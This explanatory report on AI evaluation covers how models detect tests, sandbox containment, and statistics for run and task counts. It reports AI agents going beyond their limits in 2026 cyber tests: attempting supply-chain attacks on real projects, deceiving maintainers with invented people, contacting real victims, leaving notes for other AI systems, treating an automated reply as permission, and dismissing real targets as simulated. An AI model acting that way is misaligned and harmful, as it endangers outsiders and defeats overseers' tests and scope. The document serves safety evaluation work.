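*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that better staging can make tests more realistic, but that a judge model can still usually tell them from real use. The judge sees a test transcript beside a real one and has to choose the real one. The "realism win rate" is how often it picks the test, so a judge that couldn't tell them apart would give 50%. In programming tests that tempted a model to cheat, supplying real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the model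 could prevent its own shutdown, the same materials left the rate near zero. Rewriting that scenario to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

Models can also mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues' judge rated real conversations that contained harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary programming sessions. Task cues therefore don't always make a test unrepresentative. If a task is as common in use as in the test, the model will be equally likely to suspect a test in both, and the test will still represent its behaviour. This reasoning does not cover dangerous tasks that no deployed model has yet encountered.

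### Three measures and what each misses

The most direct measure is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. A transcript's score is the share of questions to which the model answers "test". They then calculated

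AUROC = P(test scores higher than real) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

for a randomly chosen test transcript and a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each developer's family the newest model scored highest.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself make the model suspicious. AUROC partly allows for this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if the question raises every score equally. The wording of the question still matters a great deal. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. It called at most 5% of them tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but over 89% when asked about their origin. Both answers make sense because the transcripts show realistic work that someone collected into a benchmark.

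The comparison also depends on which model wrote the real transcripts, since all the judges found those by Claude models more natural. A model could also lie, and nobody has yet tested whether models answer these questions honestly. If they do, the result is closer to an upper limit on how often a model notices a test while working, because it may never think to ask itself the question.

Evaluators can instead count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. This count is usually a lower limit, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Some developers also hide part or all of their models' reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to detect recognition that a model doesn't mention. Researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real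 use. The model sometimes added the hints without saying anything about a test. Even when a model does mention a test, it may not believe it is in one. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

The third measure compares behaviour on the same request with and without signs of a test. This addresses what the evaluator wants to know, but a difference could come from the changed wording or format. If there is no difference, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, therefore argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluator measured.

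Developers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six models, and the detectors distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such detectors respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. A detector may therefore show only that the model has recognized a list of answer options.

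### Ordinary coding tasks in UK AISI's test scaffold

In a case study UK AISI published in April 2026, Souly and colleagues tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, in which one model (the auditor) simulates the user and the tools for the model under test. They found that Petri's scenarios could be unrealistic, so they built a scaffold that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

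To find out whether models could recognise a test from the scaffold alone, they had to hold the task constant. They took their own staff's Claude Code sessions, had a model summarise each as a task, and ran those tasks in the test scaffold. Three Claude models then saw a real session beside a simulated one and had to pick the test. Two did worse than chance, and the third, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which gives the simulated sessions a realism win rate of 38%.

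The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. When the models explained their choices, they often pointed to the high stakes, a cue in the task. Across all scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test, because the team couldn't read its reasoning.

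The auditor could also return to an earlier point and try again if the tested model became suspicious. Counting only the final attempt would miss any suspicion the model voiced in abandoned attempts, so the team recorded separate figures for the final attempt, any attempt and the average across attempts.

Human reviewers found no confirmed sabotage. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught, which their scenarios could not rule out. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge's simulated sessions came from the judge itself, so some judges may have been comparing two models' styles as well as two environments.

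### Paying for realism with computation

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to make Petri audits more realistic. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool response. A copy of the tested model criticises each version twice and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. Copies of the tested model then compare the versions in pairs, and the winner goes into the test.

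The second technique runs the tested model inside a real programming product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The auditor controls what the model sees by intercepting the product's messages. In Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the public version of this tool, the model gets the product's own system prompt and tools, and the auditor interacts with it as a human user would.

The table shows realism win rates, with the tested model itself as judge. Critique refinement ran on 149 scenarios. The real product ran on 24 programming scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12.

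| Tested model | All scenarios, standard audit | All scenarios, critique refinement | Programming, standard audit | Programming, real product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, and combining them in the programming scenarios worked better than using either alone. But most of these rates are still far below 50%, and only the Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gains from the real product were statistically significant. Critique refinement also optimises the test for the same model that later judges it, so some gain was to be expected. The models also made fewer unprompted remarks about testing, which is useful separate evidence.

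Critique refinement makes each audit more expensive, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried spending a similar amount on audits of 235 turns instead of 30. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of these longer audits had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. But the longer audits found more worrying behaviour, so they are the better choice for an evaluator who wants to find as many faults as possible and has little reason to think the model is hiding them.

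Greater realism also changed what the tests measured. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and GPT-5.5's audits drifted furthest from their instructions. The harmful requests also became subtler. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm hidden in routine work, although it had refused when the standard audit stated the same harm openly. That finding is valuable, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse because it was less suspicious, since the requests had changed as well.

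The researchers also repeated UK AISI's method with 50 real Claude Code tasks. With either technique alone, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was below 20%, so these models could usually spot the imitation even when the task was real. UK AISI's near-chance result may no longer hold for newer models, although the two studies also used different scaffolds and sessions.

### OpenAI's comparison with real use

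Deployment simulation replays real conversations with a model before its release. In their work on this method, Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and conventional tests for signs that the model was aware of being tested. GPT-5.2 produced all the replies. Separate copies of it classified the transcripts and searched the reasoning for remarks about testing and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people oversee or score the model.

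| Sign of awareness | Real use | Conventional tests | Ratio to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 18–19 |
| Reasoning said it was being tested | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) | 67–1,489 |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% (alignment tests) | 516–634 |

Unprompted signs of awareness of being tested were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in handmade alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour such as scheming or cheating, than in real use. In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Many of the giveaways were simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. In most of the real conversations that the classifier mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

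A worst case shows why the gap matters. Imagine a model that misbehaves at some fixed rate when it believes a conversation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a share d of the test conversations and a share f of the real ones, then

real rate of misbehaviour / measured rate = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

With f at 5.38% and d at 98.9%, misbehaviour would be about 86 times as common in real use as in the test. For replayed conversations, d could be at most 2.6 × 5.38%, or 14%, and misbehaviour would be only about 10% more common in real use than in the test. No model is known to behave this way, and a model is probably less likely to notice a test while working than when someone asks whether it is being tested.

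The comparison is also limited because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that an older one began, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model still affected judgments of realism after they had regenerated the last nine messages.

### What realism costs

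Replaying real conversations is the best of these remedies for ordinary behaviour, but it depends on private data, from which OpenAI first had to remove identifying information. Outside researchers have much less data. Kissane and colleagues drew 25 sessions from one author's own work. Ahlqvist and colleagues used some sessions from donors who did not permit publication, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the analysis. Ahlqvist and colleagues also describe LURE, a method for testing requests that past conversations don't contain. It replays a real agent session and adds the test request at the end.

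Realism filters are easier to add. A separate model reads each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look fake to be rewritten. But a filter can only improve what the auditor writes, and in the programming scenarios, running the model in the real product gave higher win rates. The airline would test in its own product anyway. However, a real product won't make an improbable request look normal, and in Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, using one did not reduce the models' remarks about being tested.

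Making tests more realistic doesn't always change the results. When Kissane and colleagues made their tests more convincing, Sonnet 4.5's cheating rates barely changed. This is only mild reassurance about that model on that task, because the tests were still recognisable as tests and a cautious model might not change its behaviour until it was almost certain that nobody was testing it.

A convincing test also gives the model no sign that its actions are only part of a test. Anthropic recreated a hacking exercise that had accidentally given its models access to the live internet, this time with a simulated internet. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every run with such an action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so the experiment can't show what the models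 would have done if the simulation had fooled them.

Making the simulation more convincing would help answer that question, but models that have met many realistic fakes could also have more reason to dismiss a real company as another fake. Labelling every exercise as a test would avoid this, but the results would be less informative about real use, and a wrong label is dangerous. In the original incidents, the instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

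## Containing the system under test

An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise can do little harm if it cannot reach that company. But evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do have a reason to allow internet access. The attacker in their threat model has the whole internet, real hacking tools and perhaps a version of the model that never refuses, so a test without these may underestimate the danger. These conditions also let a capable agent affect people outside the test. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed tests in which this had happened.

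### What each layer of containment limits

Containment starts with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the system under test can reach. Evaluators add other controls because no single control is complete.

| Layer | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Damage to the evaluator's own computers | Anything the agent does over a network connection |
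| Network allowlist | Which outside addresses the agent can contact | Misuse of the permitted addresses |
| Temporary credentials | Where a password or key works, and for how long | Misuse during the run |
| Scope written into the task | What an obedient agent will try | Agents that ignore or reinterpret the rules |
| Live monitoring | How long harmful activity goes on | Activity the monitor doesn't recognise |
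| Stop control | Damage after someone raises the alarm | Damage before that |
| Check that the task is solvable | The agent's reasons to look for forbidden routes | Agents that take those routes anyway |

The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and only its commands run in the sandbox. The scaffold sends each command to a virtual machine that holds none of the evaluator's files, and the evaluator restores that machine from a saved copy after the run. Information can still leak into the sandbox. In April 2026, UK AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

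A network allowlist refuses every connection except those to listed addresses. The equipment that enforces it must be outside the agent's machine, since an agent with full control of that machine could change any settings stored there. Evaluators can base the list on what agents have legitimately needed before, which in CAISI's tests included software, documentation and, for code-breaking tasks, a public database of factorised numbers. Each entry needs checking, because many sites that offer free software also let visitors publish it. A test that needs downloads can usually block uploads.

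In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cyber security, issued *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for tests that give agents tools, credentials or network access, or that run with weakened safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse what it has, and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. For the airline, this could mean an account that works only on the copied booking database and expires when the run ends. The guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells operators to test their emergency shutdown procedure before they need it.

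Live monitoring can stop an action before it does harm, unlike the transcript reviews that evaluators use to find cheating. A program or a second model checks each action as the agent takes it, and can let it through, block it or call a person. False alarms are the main difficulty. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless commands, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 2,000 such commands is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. If every alarm ended the run, few long runs would finish and the agent would look weaker than it is. The monitor could instead hold the flagged command until a person has looked at it.

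To keep a test valid, evaluators check that a reference solver can complete the task by the intended route. This solvability check also helps with containment, because an agent that can't succeed within the rules has more reason to try something outside them.

### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. Both settings were standard in its cyber tests.

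On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then checked all the runs with automated scans and expert reviewers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents in 10 of them. The earliest dated from 25 July, three days before the team noticed the transfers.

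In the most serious case, an agent tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people and left instructions where they expected other AI systems to find them.

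The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect. It acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent.

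No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. Isolating the machines protected the institute's other systems, but the open network still left people outside the institute exposed to the agents' actions.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 combined runs, but that is weak evidence that they were safer. If the runs were split equally, each model had about nine, and a model as prone to such actions as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs. The ten runs that included these actions were also not independent, because an evaluator can't reset the internet between runs as it can a simulated network. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

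### Causes and changes

According to UK AISI, the agents were trying to finish their assigned task and kept looking for new routes when the obvious ones failed. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its scope. That can't be the full explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. The prompt didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because the institute had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told. Its monitoring covered its systems in general and wasn't built to follow an evaluation as it ran. UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

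These causes occurred together, so the incident doesn't show how much each one mattered. To separate them, an evaluator would have to change one at a time, for example by running the same task with and without the faulty prompt. UK AISI also cautions that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The institute drew three lessons. It now requires a reason for each decision to grant internet access, and is building into its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had. It wants monitoring that can flag or block an action during the run. It also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and to limit in advance what the model could then do. They should also check that the task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

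UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it made these changes. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the changes were in place and that most evaluations could resume. AISI described the changes as the first phase of a longer effort, which the NCSC was supporting.

### Whether the agent thought its targets were real

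An agent that sincerely believed it was attacking invented people would raise less concern about its character, but it would be just as dangerous on an open network. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would do harm.

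The model often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Editing the summary to say the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the attacks. In its reasoning, the model frequently concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

The targets in the recreated evaluation were simulated, so the model may have noticed genuine clues that it didn't mention. But if it had been honestly confused, its faulty arguments should sometimes have led it to conclude that a target was real, and they never did. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but weaker results in other models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

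In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how likely an attack is in a fresh run, because each one started partway through a run that had already led to an attack. Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but those systems did not protect the people exposed by UK AISI's test.

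The agent's sincerity matters less for containment than for judging the model. UK AISI (2026) concluded that an evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

When UK AISI published its account of its incident on 4 August, a second outside tester also reported incidents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such tests, compares the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Unlike UK AISI, neither company had meant its agents to reach the systems they attacked.

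| Test | Intended setting | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | Internet open, classifiers off | Nobody had limited or was watching what agents did online | Agents targeted real people and an open-source project |
| OpenAI's internal test | Isolated | The isolation had a flaw that nobody knew about | Agents reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data |
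| OpenAI's test with Irregular | Isolated, and the prompt said so | The environment was connected to the internet, and the invented target shared its name with a real site | The model attacked the real site, believing it was still in the exercise |
| Anthropic's tests in outside environments | Isolated | A set-up error left the internet reachable | Models reached real systems in three cases; in one, real machines ran a malicious program that a model had published |

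Irregular later said that one fault in a single test scenario was behind all of its customers' disclosures. In OpenAI's case, that fault defeated two layers of containment. The network was open, but the prompt described it as closed, which gave the model a reason to treat a real site as part of the exercise. An evaluator can easily catch this kind of error by trying to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run. This check wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, where the isolation seemed to work until the agents got past it. Live monitoring and a stop control are more useful against unknown flaws because they don't depend on the isolation working.

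Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 runs. Most of those runs may not have had an open connection, so the low rate is little evidence of what the models would do with one. In Anthropic's later simulation of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in most runs.

Evaluators also can't rely on victims to notice an intrusion. Two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not detected theirs before hearing about it. SC Media's commentary therefore argues that evaluators should record the exact configuration of every evaluation, including who approved it and what changed, so that anyone who finds a fault months later can tell which runs it affected.

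These incidents have led developers to consider a wider range of risks from testing. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra have to cover both misuse by criminals and unauthorised action by the model itself, during development as well as before release.

### Local copies and full simulation

Much of what agents legitimately do online can take place on a closed network. Evaluators can download the software packages and manuals that agents usually need and serve them from a machine on that network. They can also build an imitation code-sharing site with invented projects and maintainers, much as OSWorld 2.0 includes imitations of Gmail and Slack. If an agent publishes a malicious program there, the evaluators have a record of it and nobody outside can install it.

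The copies will lack things that an agent turns out to need. Evaluators can log every request the closed network couldn't satisfy, add what was missing and repeat the run. A sparse copy, like any artificial environment, may also make the model suspect that it is being tested.

A full simulation contains no real services. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI used this approach to find out whether GPT-6 Astra would behave as Mythos 5 had. It used the auditing tool Petri, so a language model simulated every website, developer and server in the test. AISI tested Astra before its public release, and could safely leave the cyber classifiers off because no action had any effect outside the simulation.

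According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, which is direct evidence that a written rule is not enough to contain an agent.

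Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Evaluators who use such replies to keep a run going should therefore word them so that they can't be mistaken for consent. Automatically refusing any request to go beyond the listed systems would also show whether the model obeys a refusal.

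In UK AISI's view, the study's main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. The institute thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but says this is not established. The scenarios also drew on earlier incidents, so they were best suited to finding kinds of failure already seen. The institute calls finding new kinds "an urgent and open technical question".

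Full simulation is better for studying what a model will attempt than what it can achieve, because a language model simulating a server may let an attack succeed that a real server would stop. To measure whether an agent can break into a network, the evaluator needs real software on real or virtual machines, which can run on a closed network.

### When open access is still justified

The argument for open internet access is that a closed test may miss abilities an attacker could use. CAISI accepts that full internet access may be necessary for some tasks, or may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities. An agent might need an obscure tool that nobody thought to copy into the test environment, or the documentation for an unusual machine. A government that approved a model's release based on a closed test could underestimate the danger to every company the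 model might be used to attack.

But testing a model offline doesn't always understate its abilities by much. Mathur notes that both Astra models solved Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range, without internet access. Having access could hardly have changed the conclusion about them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because it might have done better with material from the web.

This suggests running the closed test first. If the model succeeds, the evaluator has shown that the ability exists without putting anyone at risk. If it fails, the transcripts may show whether it lacked something available only online. The evaluator can then supply a copy of the missing material and try again. Live access is worth considering only if a copy isn't enough and the result could change the decision about the model.

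A written case for live access should state what the agent needs online, which addresses it may contact, whom it could affect, and who will watch the run and be able to stop it. The evaluator should renew the case for each new model, since an arrangement that was safe with one model may be unsafe with its successor. No common rule currently requires any of this. AISI offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help the industry develop shared practices and later formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

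## How many tasks and runs a conclusion needs

Every run of an agent test costs money, and risky runs also need someone to watch them, so evaluators have reason to keep tests small. UK AISI's first result for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones was 3 successes in 10 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten runs would happen only about 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer if it were 65%.

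The lower end almost equals the 6.7% at which the institute, in the earlier example, would advise restricting the model. Ten runs are therefore just enough to support that advice, but not enough to show whether the attack usually works. Ten failures would be less conclusive. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten runs 5% of the time, so the evaluator could only rule out rates above that (with one-sided 95% confidence).

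Both intervals account for chance differences between runs on a single network, The Last Ones, but not for the possibility that the model might do better or worse on another company's network.

### Why more runs cannot make up for few tasks

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of uncertainty. Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from the model's randomness when it answers the same question again. If an evaluator draws N tasks at random and runs each R times,

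variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N

Here B is the variance in success rates across tasks. W measures the randomness within tasks and is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. Extra runs per task reduce only the W term, while extra tasks reduce both terms.

If the airline agent that scores 60% on 50 tasks always solves the same 30, B is 0.24 and W is zero, so the airline learns nothing more about new requests by repeating the tasks. If the agent solves every task 60% of the time, B is zero and an extra run reduces uncertainty as much as an extra task. The table is for an assumed agent between these extremes, with B = 0.16 and W = 0.08.

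| Design | Total runs | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 50 tasks, 4 runs each | 200 | ±11.8 points |
| 50 tasks, 100 runs each | 5,000 | ±11.1 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | ±6.8 points |

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 16 models and 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The models ran at a setting that kept their answers fairly predictable, so repetition might help more at settings that let answers vary more.

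Pooling all the runs as if they were independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to rank with confidence.

New tasks usually cost more than new runs, so some repetition is still worthwhile. If writing and checking a task costs t and a run costs r, the most precise design for a given budget uses √(W × t / (B × r)) runs per task. At $200 a task and $2 a run, the airline should run each task about seven times. It needs at least two runs per task to estimate W.

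The formulas assume that runs of the same task are independent. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption predicts, especially with agents. Intervals based on the assumption can therefore be too narrow.

Comparing two agents takes fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and so affects the difference less. Suppose both agents succeed about 60% of the time and their results on each task have a 0.6 correlation. With one run per task, estimating the difference to within ±10 points takes 74 shared tasks, compared with 185 separate tasks for each agent. The airline would need about 150 shared tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference.

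### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

NIST's guide *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the set. The best estimate may be about the same for both, but generalised accuracy has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the questions in a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on others like them.

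An engineer checking whether an update has broken the airline's agent can use benchmark accuracy, because the agent faces the same 50 requests before and after. The airline needs generalised accuracy to predict how the agent will handle next month's customers.

Keller and colleagues tested their method on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They used a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, it says that

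log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The mixed model treats the questions' difficulties as a sample from a wider distribution, which lets it estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that this method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, which the evaluator has to check against the data.

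The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. A group of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across runs, but their success varied more from question to question. Rewriting a few hard questions might therefore change the table score considerably, while the argument score depends more on chance in each run.

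A statistical model cannot correct an unrepresentative sample. Researchers wrote τ-bench's airline tasks rather than drawing them at random from real requests, so generalised accuracy on them means accuracy on other tasks those researchers might have written.

### Hierarchical models and stopping early

Agent tests have more levels than a list of questions. Runs belong to tasks, tasks belong to families such as refunds or group bookings, and the evaluator may repeat everything with several scaffolds. AISI's *HiBayES* introduces a package of hierarchical models for such data. A hierarchical model estimates each task's success rate partly from that task's runs and partly from similar tasks. Suppose refund tasks average 60% and an agent passes one of them in both of its two runs. If the average gets as much weight as five runs, the estimate for that task is (5 × 60% + 2 × 100%) / 7, or 71%,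 rather than 100%.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the data's hierarchical structure gave biased estimates, which can make two AI models look different when they aren't. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical statistical models gave the most stable results when data were scarce. The paper also promotes the HiBayES package, so an independent comparison would be useful.

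Evaluators can save runs by stopping once they know enough, but some reasons for stopping can bias the reported success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of runs, and the evaluator stops at the first success and reports one success out of however many runs it took. The reported rate will average about 26%.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool that stops testing when the estimate is precise enough or when more data no longer changes the estimate's interval. Otherwise, testing continues to the end of the planned budget. Neither stopping rule depends on whether the evaluator likes the result. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since the purpose of a misuse test may be to detect a single rare success.

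In trials, optstop cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the conclusions. The evaluations in *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, had 200 tasks with ten planned runs each, and AISI accepts that the tool would save less on a smaller test. The trials also used public benchmarks such as MATH and WritingBench, so they are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on tests of long network attacks. Evaluators can first run the full test as normal and have the tool calculate what it would have skipped.

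### Reliable enough for the job

The airline can't tell from an average success rate whether the agent will keep succeeding at the same kind of request. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. If p is 90%, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

Now suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but the chance of passing all eight attempts, averaged over the tasks, is

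½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8^8 = 58%

The airline could let this agent handle the half of requests it completes reliably on its own and have staff check the rest. But for eight customers with randomly chosen requests, the chance that all eight requests succeed is 43% in both cases.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions and give twelve measures for them:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources.
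- **Robustness:** whether performance holds up under changed conditions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks the rules and how bad the consequences are.

They combine the first three into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

They ran their 15 models five times per task on the same 26 τ-bench airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants. Across two years of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

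A consistency score can mislead on its own. For outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues average (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task the agent always fails scores 1, the same as a task it always solves. Five runs are also few for this measure. A task the agent has a 50% chance of solving on each run should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

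Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better than earlier models' did. Calibration alone has limited use, though. If an airline's agent reports 80% confidence on every request and succeeds on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't tell which requests to pass to staff. Models generally got better at telling likely successes from likely failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

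The study used one scaffold per benchmark and, where possible, the least random model setting, so its results may overstate reliability in normal use. With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models on that benchmark could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

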